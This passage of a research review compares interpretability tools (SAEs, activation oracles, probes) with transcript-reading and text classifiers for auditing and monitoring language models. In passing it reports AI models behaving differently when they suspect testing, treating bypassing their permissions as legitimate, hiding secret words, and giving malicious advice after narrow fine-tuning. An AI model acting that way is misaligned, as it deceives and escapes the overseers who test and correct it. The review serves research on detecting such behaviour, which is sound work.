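The final version scored 82.7% on car models without explanations, compared with 80.7% for RelP alone. It scored 80.6% against 79.2% on the other two subjects, and 79.5% against 78.7% on the misleading models. Most of these gains are within the margin of error. Several of the changes behind them did not involve the model's internals. For instance, the agent added a search for simple rules that fit the ten examples and told GPT-5.1 to check its rule against all ten. The agent discarded more than 45 other ideas, including SAE features, attention weights and probes.

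Zhong and colleagues take this as a sign that larger gains would need substantially new methods. The search is modest evidence for that, because it covered one day, one agent and a fixed set of inputs. It also showed that scores can be noisy, since the same code scored 83.5% on one run of a quick check with four models and 77.3% on another.

### The language model in the middle

Every tool's output had to pass through GPT-5.1, so a low score could mean that the output was uninformative or that GPT-5.1 misused it. One published example shows the second problem. The planted rule used drivetrain, horsepower and colour, and those three fields had the highest attribution scores. But GPT-5.1 wrote a rule that used only drivetrain and colour, apparently because it had been instructed to start simple. Its predictions were 75% accurate. Sheshadri and colleagues had found that their auditing agents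 could also fail to draw the right conclusion from the evidence they had.

The reader's conclusions also vary between runs. Wang and colleagues ran the RelP method five times on one depth-3 model. Its accuracy ranged from 47% to 87%, and it produced a different rule almost every time. On a depth-1 model, it found the correct rule in all five runs. Averaging over 240 models removes most of this variation, but an auditor with one model would have to repeat the analysis several times.

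### Ten inputs chosen at random

The fixed budget makes the comparison between tools clean, but it also removes the black-box tester's best option, which is to change one field while holding the others fixed. For example, an auditor who wants to know whether a car's condition matters can submit the same car twice, once as new and once as used. Zhong and colleagues used much the same method to establish which fields really mattered, changing each field many times and checking whether the answer changed. Their auditors couldn't do this because they had to work with ten random inputs.

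With ten fields, changing each one once takes eleven runs, only one more than the budget. This wouldn't find every relevant field, since some matter only on certain paths and a changed number might not cross its cut-off. But nobody has shown that RelP would keep its lead over a tester who could choose the inputs. The team lists adaptive querying as a next step. For now, the results support only the narrower claim that RelP helps when the auditor has a small, fixed record of a model's decisions and access to its weights.

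### Artificial rules in a small model

All the main results come from one 2-billion-parameter model. The rules are also simpler than their depth suggests. The team assigned the answers at the ends of the branches at random, so some tests don't affect the outcome. Wang and colleagues found that 10 of the 20 depth-2 rules they examined depend on only one field.

The training also damaged the models. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of them more gently and ran nine of the methods on both versions. The logit lens tended to improve most on the models that recovered the most general ability, so its poor result may be partly due to the damage. In one of their own checks, Zhong and colleagues mixed ordinary web text into the training, and the logit lens beat the baseline by 82.8% to 78.4%. That check used only 60 models, and mixing in chat data produced no such gain, so the result may be chance.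 Still, the case against the logit lens is less certain than it looks from the main table.

The SAEs and the circuit tracer had a different handicap, because their features came from the original Gemma model and the team didn't retrain them on the altered copies. According to the blog post, this was mainly to save money and keep the comparison fair, since training an SAE on the relevant inputs might leak extra examples. The choice is realistic because auditors often have to use tools that haven't been retrained, but the results don't show what a well-fitted SAE could do.

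According to the blog post, models in the "no explanation" condition sometimes gave relevant information anyway when asked for a reason. This may explain why the models' own explanations scored slightly above the baseline in that condition, and it shows how hard it is to keep black-box questioning from revealing anything relevant.

Zhong and colleagues argue that their negative results should carry over to real audits, which are harder than this test. The blog post also treats the negative results as more reliable than the positive ones, because each field here corresponds to a few words of the input, which makes attribution unusually easy. But the same fact weakens the argument that the failures of SAEs and the logit lens carry over. Feature attribution is meant for finding which of ten named fields affects an answer, while SAEs and the logit lens are better suited to detecting a concept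 that the input doesn't mention, as when an SAE pointed auditors towards a hidden attitude to AI regulation. A tool that fails here fails to predict decisions from listed facts, but it could still be useful for other kinds of questions.

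## Predicting how prompt edits change ordinary behaviour

The models in *Pando* followed rules that researchers had invented. In August 2026, Karvonen and colleagues published a similar test on behaviour nobody had planted, mostly mistakes and odd choices that chat models make on real users' prompts. In their method, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), a predictor predicts whether a given change to a prompt would alter the model's behaviour, and the team checks the answer by making the change and running the model again.

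### Explanations as aids to prediction

The test applies a standard called counterfactual simulatability, which Chen, Zhong and colleagues defined in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023). By this standard, an explanation of a model's output on one input is good if it helps someone predict the model's output on other inputs. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a model that answers that dolphins swim and explains that all aquatic animals swim. A user would infer that the model will also answer that starfish swim. If it answers that they don't, the explanation has misled the user, even though the answer about dolphins was right.

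To measure what an explanation adds, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) has a predictor $P$ answer twice. The predictor sees the original input $x$, the model's answer $y$ and the changed input $x'$, first without the explanation $e$ and then with it:

$$\hat{y}_1 = P(x, y, x'), \qquad \hat{y}_2 = P(x, y, e, x')$$

The explanation is useful if the second prediction is right more often than the first. In CHIVE, $e$ is the output of an interpretability tool. An explanation can pass this test without correctly describing the model's internal mechanism, because the test scores only the predictions.

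### From an odd answer to a tested claim

In one case, a prompt asked Gemma-3-27B, an open Google model, to explain an animation script that contained a function called `randomNum(max, min)`. The function multiplies a random fraction by `max`, rounds down and adds `min`. With the values 10 and 2 it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma said 2 to 9. The investigation had four steps:

1. **Sample.** Run the model 30 times on each prompt. The evaluation started from 4,714 prompts, mostly from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
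2. **Screen.** Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs at least 30% of the time. It also writes a yes-or-no question that identifies the behaviour in a single response. Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses.
3. **Investigate.** An agent tries 10 to 15 edits to the prompt and collects 30 new responses for each. Renaming the parameters `a` and `b` cut the error to 1 response in 30.
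4. **Verify.** A judge model scores how well the experiments support the explanation. The team kept investigations that scored at least 8 out of 10.

Gemma still made the error 93% of the time when it saw the function without the rest of the script, so the surrounding code wasn't the cause. Calling the parameters "upper" and "lower" gave an error rate of 57%. Adding a comment that explained what the two parameters did reduced the rate only to 73%. The agent concluded that Gemma relies on names that suggest a range instead of following the arithmetic.

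This explanation is specific and supported by measurements, and the agent reached it using only black-box methods. Such an investigation costs about $1.90 in API charges, plus the cost of running the target model. A lighter version, with fewer edits and 10 responses per edit, costs about $0.90.

Karvonen and colleagues turned each investigation into up to four claims that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They labelled a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. With only 30 responses for each version of the prompt, chance can easily move a rate by 10 or 15 points, so the gap between the thresholds keeps most of the labels reliable. The false claims were plausible because they came from ideas that the agent had thought worth testing. The team removed claims with vague causes, results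 that didn't repeat or edits that changed several things at once, which left 1,294 claims for Gemma and 1,497 for Qwen3-8B, a smaller open model.

### Three tools against a reader of the transcript

The main predictor was Claude Opus 4.8. It read the transcript and one claim, then gave the probability that the claim was true. The baseline predictor had nothing else to go on. The others could also make up to five calls to one of three tools:

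- **Activation oracle.** The predictor chooses a stretch of the transcript and asks a question about the model's activations there.
- **Natural language autoencoder.** The predictor chooses up to 32 tokens per call and gets a description of the activation at each.
- **Sparse autoencoder.** The predictor chooses up to 32 tokens per call and gets the 15 strongest features at each, with automatically written labels.

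The activation oracle is a copy of the target model, fine-tuned on conversational questions, yes-or-no classification and guessing the text just before or after an activation. *Activation Oracles* (2025) used about a million training examples, and training took only 10 processor-hours for Qwen3-8B. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) lists the known faults, including made-up details and vague answers. An oracle may also reconstruct the nearby text from the activations and answer from that text. Such an answer would add nothing in CHIVE, because the predictor already has the transcript.

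The table shows AUROC scores on Gemma for three predictors. AUROC is the ranking measure called AUC earlier, and 0.5 is chance level.

| Predictor | Transcript only | Activation oracle | Natural language autoencoder | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No predictor did better with a tool than with the transcript alone, and two of the tools made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. No tool helped Opus 4.8 predict Qwen3-8B's behaviour either.

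With the natural language autoencoder, Opus 4.8 predicted more often that an edit wouldn't matter. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that did matter and rose from 74% to 81% on those that didn't. Overall accuracy dropped by about two points. AUROC hardly moved because it depends only on how the predictor ranks the claims, not on how readily it answers yes. The other two tools shifted answers in the same direction, but by less.

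The result is more credible because the researchers knew how to use these tools and had no obvious reason to want them to fail. Karvonen led the work on activation oracles, and his three co-authors on CHIVE helped build the natural language autoencoder.

### Attempts to rescue the tools

The team varied the number of tool calls from two to ten and the number of tokens per call from 16 to 64. The change in AUROC ranged from −0.012 to +0.004, and every result was compatible with zero. On short transcripts, they gave the predictor the autoencoder's description of every token at once, in case it had been choosing the wrong tokens. They rewrote the instructions by hand, then ran Claude Fable 5 overnight to improve the prompts and settings for each tool. They also trained more activation oracles on new data. None of these changes led to an improvement.

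The result didn't change when the team dropped the quality filters, raising the number of Gemma claims to 4,433, or when it let Qwen3-8B reason before answering. The baseline rose to 0.87 in the second case, apparently because the visible reasoning made prediction easier. The tools still didn't help when the team kept only the claims on which the baseline was unsure.

### Causes missing from the outputs

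The predictors used the tools' output. In one successful case, Gemma had recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. The predictor had to estimate the probability that adding a reminder that chatbots must reply in natural language would change the recommendation. The autoencoder's descriptions contained no sign that Gemma represented MiniLM's limitation, so the predictor correctly lowered its estimate from 0.50 to 0.25.

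In another case, the autoencoder's descriptions misled the predictor. Gemma had filled in a request about the streaming site Twitch with the channel name "xqc", which the user hadn't mentioned and which Gemma had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default wouldn't matter. Without the descriptions, it had found that the name appeared nowhere else in the prompt and had leaned towards the right answer.

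Karvonen and colleagues then had a language model search the autoencoder's descriptions for explicit statements that the edited part of the prompt caused the behaviour. It found such statements for three of the 479 claims where the edit had changed the behaviour, or 0.6%. Searching the description of every token, rather than just those the predictor had chosen, raised this to 1.2%. Vaguer supporting clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. But adding these clues to the transcript-only prediction raised AUROC by just 0.001, so the predictor could already read most of them in the transcript.

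### Why planted behaviour is easier to find

Similar tools helped in some auditing games, where a planted behaviour often leaves an out-of-place concept in the activations. For a model hiding a secret word, a successful strategy is to list the concepts active as it begins to answer, then pick out any that the conversation doesn't contain. No concept stands out in this way when Gemma misreads `randomNum`. An accurate description of the activations would mention both the words "max" and "min" from the prompt and the wrong range from the answer, but the predictor needs to know whether those words caused the wrong range.

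It isn't clear why that information is missing. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that activations may never contain enough of it, in which case a tool would have to examine weights or circuits. Or activations may contain enough, but current tools fail to extract it. Karvonen and colleagues tested only tools that read activations, not gradient-based attribution, which gave the only reliable gains in *Pando*. Gradient-based attribution seems the most obvious method to try next because it measures sensitivity to the input.

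### How far the null result reaches

Karvonen and colleagues accept that nobody needs a tool for this task, since anyone with access to the model could run the edit. They allowed only read-only tools because a predictor that could edit the prompt would have been running the experiment it was supposed to predict, and steering or patching would have come close to that. The result is therefore not evidence against steering or patching.

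*Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments* treats the task as a checkable stand-in for questions that nobody can settle by editing a prompt. How good a stand-in it is remains debatable, because every behaviour in the test has a cause that a tester can edit, which favours black-box methods. Marks, a co-author, commented that the test was fair and that the result lowered his opinion of the tools. But he had expected them to be most useful elsewhere. One of his examples is a model that refrains from serious harm because it suspects, without saying so, that it is being tested, when testers can't build a scenario realistic enough to remove the suspicion. Another is an answer with flaws too subtle for people to notice, which the model itself represents as flawed.

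Marks also points to a case from the study where a tool could plausibly have helped. A model that had to choose two shows from a list of 14 picked *Phineas and Ferb* every time, and in its visible reasoning it gave the show's popularity as the reason. The show was first on the list, and when the investigating agent moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses. An unusually strong internal signal for "first in the list" would have revealed the effect of position. Marks thinks the tools may sometimes have provided such clues, but that misleading ones cancelled out the benefit.

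It is also unclear how much better than the transcript reader a predictor could have done. Some edits may have effects that nobody could predict without running the edited prompts, so a perfect score may be impossible, but the training results below suggest that some improvement was probably possible.

In its system cards, Anthropic uses these tools to support some claims about what a model believed, for instance that it regarded bypassing its permissions as legitimate. As Karvonen and colleagues point out in a post on the company's Alignment Science blog, that belief is reassuring only if the model wouldn't have bypassed them without it, which is a counterfactual claim. They conclude that causal claims based on tool outputs are only "suggestive evidence". They also note that most of these case studies don't include what a reader of the transcript alone would have concluded. Adding that comparison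 would take little effort.

Researchers often defend the tools as a source of hypotheses instead of answers. Karvonen and colleagues tested this on four published successes of the natural language autoencoder, including the faulty training data that made Claude answer English prompts in Russian. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models, Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, without giving the cause, and asked for five guesses. The published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts for every behaviour and both models. For the Russian answers, it was there in all ten of Opus 4.1's attempts and six of Opus 4.5's. The people who wrote the descriptions knew the causes, which may have helped the models. Even so, the results partly supply the baseline that the Russian case lacked, and suggest that the hard part is usually choosing between hypotheses.

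### Training models to predict their own behaviour

The same experiments were more useful as training data. Karvonen and colleagues showed a model its own transcript and one claim, and trained it to answer yes or no. Qwen3-8B learned from 36,824 claims based on Opus's investigations. The much larger Qwen3.5-397B learned from 40,368 claims based on its own investigations of itself, so its gains can't come from imitating a stronger model.

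They then tried a task that the training hadn't covered. Each prompt contained a hint, and the model had to say whether its answer would change without the hint. In one version, the hint was the user's opinion on who was in the wrong in a personal dispute. In the other, exam questions came with hints such as a professor's supposed answer. Half of the hints had changed the model's answer, so guessing would score 50%. The published error rates imply the following accuracies.

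| Model and type of hint | Before training | After training | Opus 4.8 reading the transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, user's opinion | 50% | 87% | 78% |
| Qwen3-8B, exam hint | 50% | 65% | 83% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, user's opinion | 50% | 56% | 65% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, exam hint | 59% | 72% | 80% |

The larger model's accuracy understates what it learned, because it rarely answered yes even when it ranked the cases well. On new CHIVE claims, including some from simulated safety tests, both trained models came within 0.03 AUROC of Opus 4.8. On the unfiltered claims they exceeded it by 0.015 and 0.033, mainly where the cause was vague. So the transcript reader had evidently missed some information useful for prediction.

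Other teams have found that models need such training. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, added a misleading statement to a simple maths problem. The statement changed GPT-5.5's answer in 9 of 10 trials and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in all 10, yet both models predicted that their answers would stay the same. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, trained models to state whether their answer depended on information in the prompt. They obtained the labels by removing the information and rerunning the model. Training raised Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy from 0.49 to 0.86, where guessing scores 0.50. Eleven frontier models without this training scored at most 0.66. But training only on users' suggestions made the model worse at judging whether its answer depended on other kinds of information.

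A model that predicts itself well hasn't necessarily learned to examine its own processing. Karvonen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on the data about Qwen3-8B, and it predicted Qwen as well as Qwen predicted itself. The reverse was also true, so both models could have learned general facts about how the target behaves. The evidence is mixed, however. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li et al., 2025) found that Qwen3-8B was the best at predicting how changes to its own activations would affect its output. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (Tang, Kim et al., 2026) shows one way accurate self-reports can mislead. After ordinary fine-tuning, the models in that study relied on signals that merely correlated with the internal value they were reporting. Training on deliberately altered values reduced this reliance.

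Yes-or-no predictions could spare an auditor some model runs when she has many possible edits to consider, though nobody has measured how many. An explanation that names a cause she hadn't thought of would be more useful, but training models to write explanations worked less well. When Karvonen and colleagues trained the models to write full explanations, the larger model's accuracy at identifying whether a hint had influenced it rose from 59% to 68%, but the smaller model didn't improve. On new CHIVE claims, the trained models' explanations helped weak predictors but made strong ones less accurate, because the explanations described specific edits with confidence and were often wrong.

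## Probes and sparse autoencoders against simple classifiers

A probe supports the claim that a text has some property, such as asking for help with a cyberattack. This is a simpler claim than a prediction of an edit's effect, which requires some knowledge of causes. Anyone with reliable labels can check whether a text has the property, and researchers have done so for hundreds of properties. The main alternative to a probe is a classifier that takes only the text as input, which can be a second language model or a program that counts words.

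### Training and scoring a linear probe

To train a linear probe, a researcher runs the model on labelled texts and saves an activation $h$ for each. The probe multiplies every number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to minimise the average of the following loss, where $y$ is 1 for texts with the property and 0 for the others:

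$$-\left[\,y \ln p + (1-y)\ln(1-p)\,\right]$$

The loss is close to zero when the probe is confident and right, and very large when it is confident and wrong. If an activation has three numbers, $h = (3, 1, 2)$, and the probe has weights $w = (1, -2, 0.5)$ and bias $b = -1$, the total is $3 - 2 + 1 - 1 = 1$, so $p$ is about 0.73. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

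The user then chooses a threshold above which the probe flags a text. Suppose 20 of 1,000 messages are harmful. Two thresholds might give these results:

| Threshold | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Share of flagged messages that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18 of 20 (90%) | 49 of 980 (5%) | 27% |
| 0.9 | 14 of 20 (70%) | 5 of 980 (0.5%) | 74% |

AUC, the ranking measure used earlier, doesn't require choosing a threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing methods. But it doesn't depend on how rare harmful messages are, so a probe with a high AUC can still produce mostly false alarms.

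### Sparse autoencoders on 113 tasks

If an SAE's features match real concepts, a probe built on a few of them should need fewer examples and be less likely to pick up coincidences in the data. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball.

Each task used the activation at the text's last token, mostly from Gemma-2-9B. The baseline probes used this activation directly, with five standard methods including logistic regression (the linear probe described above) and small neural networks. The SAE probes used only the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the two classes.

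The team tested what an SAE would add for someone who already had the standard methods. For each task, they picked the probe with the best AUC on validation data, first from the standard methods alone and then with SAE probes included, and compared the two picks on new test data. With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, they picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, but including SAE probes slightly lowered average performance. SAE probes also didn't help when examples were scarce or one class was rare. In direct comparisons, logistic regression did better on average than an SAE probe, both with wrongly labelled training data and on altered prompts.

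A well-labelled feature can mislead. In one test, a feature that responded to mentions of living rooms detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99. Its AUC fell to 0.64 when the prompts were translated into French, because it responded only to the English words.

Anthropic researchers had earlier found a slight advantage for SAE probes on one dataset, using each feature's highest value over all the tokens. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same on 60 of their tasks, the share on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the baseline probes still used only the last token. When the team let the baselines use every token too, the SAE probes' share fell to 8.7%. In a follow-up post, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the team writes that promising results for SAEs kept disappearing throughout the project when they looked hard for a strong baseline, although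 they had wanted SAEs to win.

### Harmful requests at Google DeepMind

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result on one practical task, detecting prompts in which a user wants help with something harmful. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts to Gemma 2 9B and tested them on 3,850 from different sources. Some test prompts only looked harmful, such as those asking for synonyms of words in a harmful request.

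A plain linear probe was nearly perfect even on the new kinds of prompt. A probe on a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. A probe on about 20 features fit the data and did well on similar prompts, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new kinds, where the team had expected SAEs to do better. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations also did worse than one trained on the originals, which suggests the reconstructions had lost information relevant to harmful intent.

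The team decided to give SAE research a lower priority because of several negative results from different groups and known faults of SAEs. They still expected SAEs to be useful for exploring puzzling behaviour.

### Five hundred concepts and a word counter

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared how well different methods detect a concept in a text and steer a model to write about it. The 500 concepts came from the automatic labels of SAE features, a choice that ought to favour SAEs. A language model wrote 144 training examples for each concept. The tests used two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

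For steering, a judge model gave each response separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for containing the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any one makes the overall score zero. The table gives averages over both models.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
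| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 (a direction trained for both jobs) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE feature chosen using the examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| LoRA (a cheap form of fine-tuning) | – | 0.615 |

The word counter came within three points of the best method without using the model's activations. Wu and colleagues point out that it exploits statistical regularities in machine-written text, so this detection test gives little evidence that activations are needed to recognise these concepts. Choosing an SAE feature by its performance on the examples, rather than by its label, raised the AUC from 0.695 to 0.917, so poor labels probably explain much of the SAE's deficit.

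The linear probe was among the best methods for detecting concepts but scored below the SAEs on steering. Evidently, a direction can predict a concept well and still have little effect on what the model writes.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, offer a partial rebuttal. They labelled SAE features by matching them to users' tags on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and kept the best matches among features that seemed likely to influence the model's output. With these features, SAEs steered Gemma 2 almost as well as LoRA, but worse than prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen consider the comparison with prompting somewhat unfair, since developers train these models to follow instructions.

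The rebuttal supports the view that AxBench's labels held SAEs back. However, Jørgensen and Hansen kept the concepts that the SAE represented best, whereas AxBench tested every method on the same 500 concepts. Their method also needs labelled data, so it loses the SAE's main advantage over a probe. Even if it is unfair to compare SAEs with prompting, which developers train models to respond to, someone who only wants a model to write about baseball has no reason to avoid prompting.

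### Monitoring requests to Gemini

Linear probes did well enough in these tests that a company might want to use them. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe probes that detect when users ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks, and say their work informed Google's use of such probes in its products. The model computes its activations anyway, so a probe adds almost no cost, while having a comparably capable language model read every request could double the cost of the service.

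A plain linear probe averages its scores over all the tokens, which works badly on long prompts. If a prompt has 20 harmful tokens that score 5 each and 100,000 harmless tokens that score −1 each, the average is about −0.999, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. The team's preferred probe instead takes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest result, which here is 5.

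The main measure is a weighted error over nine test sets. False alarms on ordinary requests count ten times as much as missed attacks, because nearly all real requests are harmless. The table also shows some of the separate error rates.

| Classifier | False alarms, ordinary coding requests | Missed attacks, short prompts | Missed attacks, long prompts | Missed attacks, several turns | Weighted error |
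|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 16.0% | 13.4% | 20.9% | 2.21% |
| Preferred probe | 0.7% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.7% | 11.4% | 55.4% | 27.4% | 3.71% |
| Plain linear probe | 1.1% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 6.18% |

In Kramár and colleagues' main results, the language models Flash and Pro have a lower weighted error than every probe, although they write that one of their probes outperforms all the language models. The better probes, including the preferred one, beat Flash Lite, the cheapest of the three models. The difference in cost matters more than the difference in error, since a language-model classifier costs more than 10,000 times as much as a probe.

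A false-alarm rate of 0.7% is still high for a popular service. If it held for a million ordinary requests, the probe would wrongly flag 7,000 of them. If there were also 100 short attacks, the probe would catch about 91, so only around 1.3% of the requests it flagged would be attacks.

The team therefore combined the two methods. The probe decides alone when its score is very low or very high, and passes uncertain cases to a language model. With Flash as that model, the combination had a lower error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the inference cost. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the gain in accuracy is uncertain, but the saving is much too large to be noise.

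This is the clearest case so far of a white-box method that is worth using. But it supports only the weak reading of the question, because a language model that reads the request can make the same judgement, although it costs more to run. The comparison leaves out the work of preparing a probe. Cybersecurity experts labelled some of the data, and the team trained each probe design 100 times from different random starts to pick a good one, whereas a language-model classifier needed only a written prompt.

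### Properties that the text may not show

Besides saving money, a probe could detect properties of a model that leave no trace in its text. Deception is an example, since a lie and an honest mistake can consist of the same words. Kramár and colleagues cite experiments by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) as evidence that probes can detect deceptive intent. They summarize this and related work as showing that probes often detect their target earlier and more cheaply than classifiers that read the text.

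Labels for deception are harder to obtain than labels for cyberattacks. Training a deception probe requires examples in which the model is known to be lying, and the easiest way to get them is to instruct it to lie. A probe that works on those examples might not work on a model that lies without being told to. A text-only monitor is also competitive when a statement concerns a public fact, because a language model can often be used to check it. The probe would have the greatest advantage on statements that can't be verified another way, but its accuracy on those statements would also be hard to check.

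### Whether a probe is interpretability

All of this assumes that a probe is an interpretability method. Sam Marks, who worked on the auditing game and CHIVE, thinks it usually isn't. In an exchange about the DeepMind results, Marks argued that a probe should count as a non-interpretability baseline when researchers use it only as a classifier and ignore the direction it finds.

This seems right, because the Gemini probe produces a number between 0 and 1 that people can act on without understanding anything about Gemini. The probe is still a white-box method, so its success is an argument for having access to activations, but not for explaining them.

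Whether a probe counts as an interpretability method also affects what the negative results mean. If it does, DeepMind's experiment shows one interpretability method beating another, and if it doesn't, the experiment shows ordinary machine learning beating interpretability. Marks accepts the broader conclusion that interpretability wins on fewer tasks than people had thought, but he denies that the experiment was a good test of SAEs. He says that even if an SAE split activations perfectly into concepts, a probe limited to a few of those concepts might not generalise better than one that uses the whole activation.

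The same probe can become an interpretability tool if someone studies what it responds to. Kantamneni and colleagues found that an SAE feature that responded mostly to punctuation could distinguish human text from ChatGPT's in one dataset with an AUC of 0.82. The machine-written texts tended to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. They then ran their ordinary logistic regression probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text, and it too was most active on punctuation, which revealed the same flaw in the data.

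Marks expects interpretability to be most valuable where no available data can separate a good rule from a bad one. His example is a classifier that guesses people's professions from their biographies, trained on data in which profession and gender always coincide. A person can identify the SAE features about gender and remove them without biographies that break the pattern. Deleting gendered words from the text later turned out to work well too, and Marks concedes that the task was therefore easier than he had expected. Another participant in the exchange doubted that the problem would arise in practice, because a developer could put the same effort into collecting better data.

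### Concepts that nobody thought to label

A probe can find only concepts that its trainer has already named. In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng and colleagues (2025) argue that the negative results on SAEs all involve concepts specified in advance, whereas SAEs are most useful for discovering concepts that nobody had in mind. A fairness auditor might use an SAE to find an unexpected influence on a model's decisions, and a medical researcher might use one to find an unexpected predictor of illness.

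Kantamneni and colleagues worked with CoLA, an established collection of English sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One feature, from an SAE with about a million features, seemed to respond to ungrammatical text. Its AUC on the task was only 0.76, so it often disagreed with the labels. The team read sentences that the feature marked as ungrammatical but that were labelled grammatical in CoLA. Many looked ungrammatical, so the team suspected that the labels were wrong.

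To check CoLA's labels, the researchers had three language models judge 1,000 random sentences, and the majority vote disagreed with the labels on 25% of them. CoLA's creators had found 13% disagreement in a similar check with native speakers, so the language models may have been too strict. Both figures support the claim that a substantial share of the labels are doubtful.

The team then trained three classifiers on the original labels and tested them against the vote on new sentences. All three were about equally accurate overall. On the sentences where the vote contradicted the label, the single feature did best, followed by a probe with 128 features, and logistic regression did considerably worse. This is not clear evidence in favor of SAEs, because with about equal overall accuracy, the single feature must have done worse on the sentences with correct labels. It agreed with the labels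 less often in general, which helped on the sentences where the labels were wrong.

The discovery didn't depend on the SAE either. The team later found that logistic regression also picked out mislabelled sentences, most of which were ungrammatical. The vote that confirmed the claim could also have produced it, if someone had thought to run it first. The 25% figure describes a dataset and isn't direct evidence of how Gemma behaves.

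An SAE's list of concepts may also be far from complete. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes tests on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of those features, although their reconstructions captured about 71% of the variation in the data. An auditor can still follow up whatever an SAE finds, but shouldn't infer that the model lacks a concept just because no SAE feature represents it.

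The case for using SAEs for discovery therefore rests, for now, on speed and convenience. Public catalogues already describe many SAE features, and one SAE offers many leads, while a probe offers one. Smith and colleagues used SAEs to quickly spot formatting differences between their harmful and harmless prompts, such as whether a prompt ended with a bracket. They removed these differences before comparing the methods, and note that doing so may have helped the linear probes. They think they could plausibly have found the same flaws without SAEs given more time, but they didn't measure how much more.

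## Internal signals that precede or predict failures

Developers want to know how a model will behave in situations that nobody has tested. If they could forecast this from an internal measurement, later tests could confirm or refute the forecast.

To predict a failure, researchers have to choose the measurement, the reading that counts as a warning and the predicted failure before seeing the outcome. If they choose the measurement afterwards, even a perfect match may mean little. Suppose 10 of 20 models misbehave, and an SAE has 2.1 million features that are pure noise. The chance that a given feature is stronger in all ten bad models than in any of the good ones is 1 in 184,756, so about 11 features would separate the two groups perfectly by luck. Researchers have to test a feature found this way on new models before calling it a predictor.

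### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported that GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on insecure code, gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, a behavior called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced it at OpenAI by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. A model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

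The main behavioural test has 44 prompts of this kind. A grader model scores each coherent answer from 1 to 5 for malice, and only answers that score 4 or 5 count as misaligned.

The team then looked for what the training had changed inside the model, using an SAE with 2.1 million features:

1. Run the model on the 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning, and record the average strength of every feature.
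2. Rank the features by how much they rose, averaged over nine misaligned models, and keep the top 1,000.
3. Steer the original model with each of these, and keep the ten that cause the most misalignment while leaving the text coherent.
4. Read the texts on which those ten features are strongest.

The feature with the largest effect activated strongly on quotes from morally questionable characters and on prompts that try to defeat safety training by giving the model a new personality. The team called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced answers in the style of a comically evil character, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed their misbehaviour.

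Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many characters from its original training text. Fine-tuning on bad advice then strengthens a character who gives bad advice, because that character makes the examples easier to predict, and the character's other habits become stronger too. In support of this, steering the original model with the feature improved its predictions of the bad-advice data without further training.

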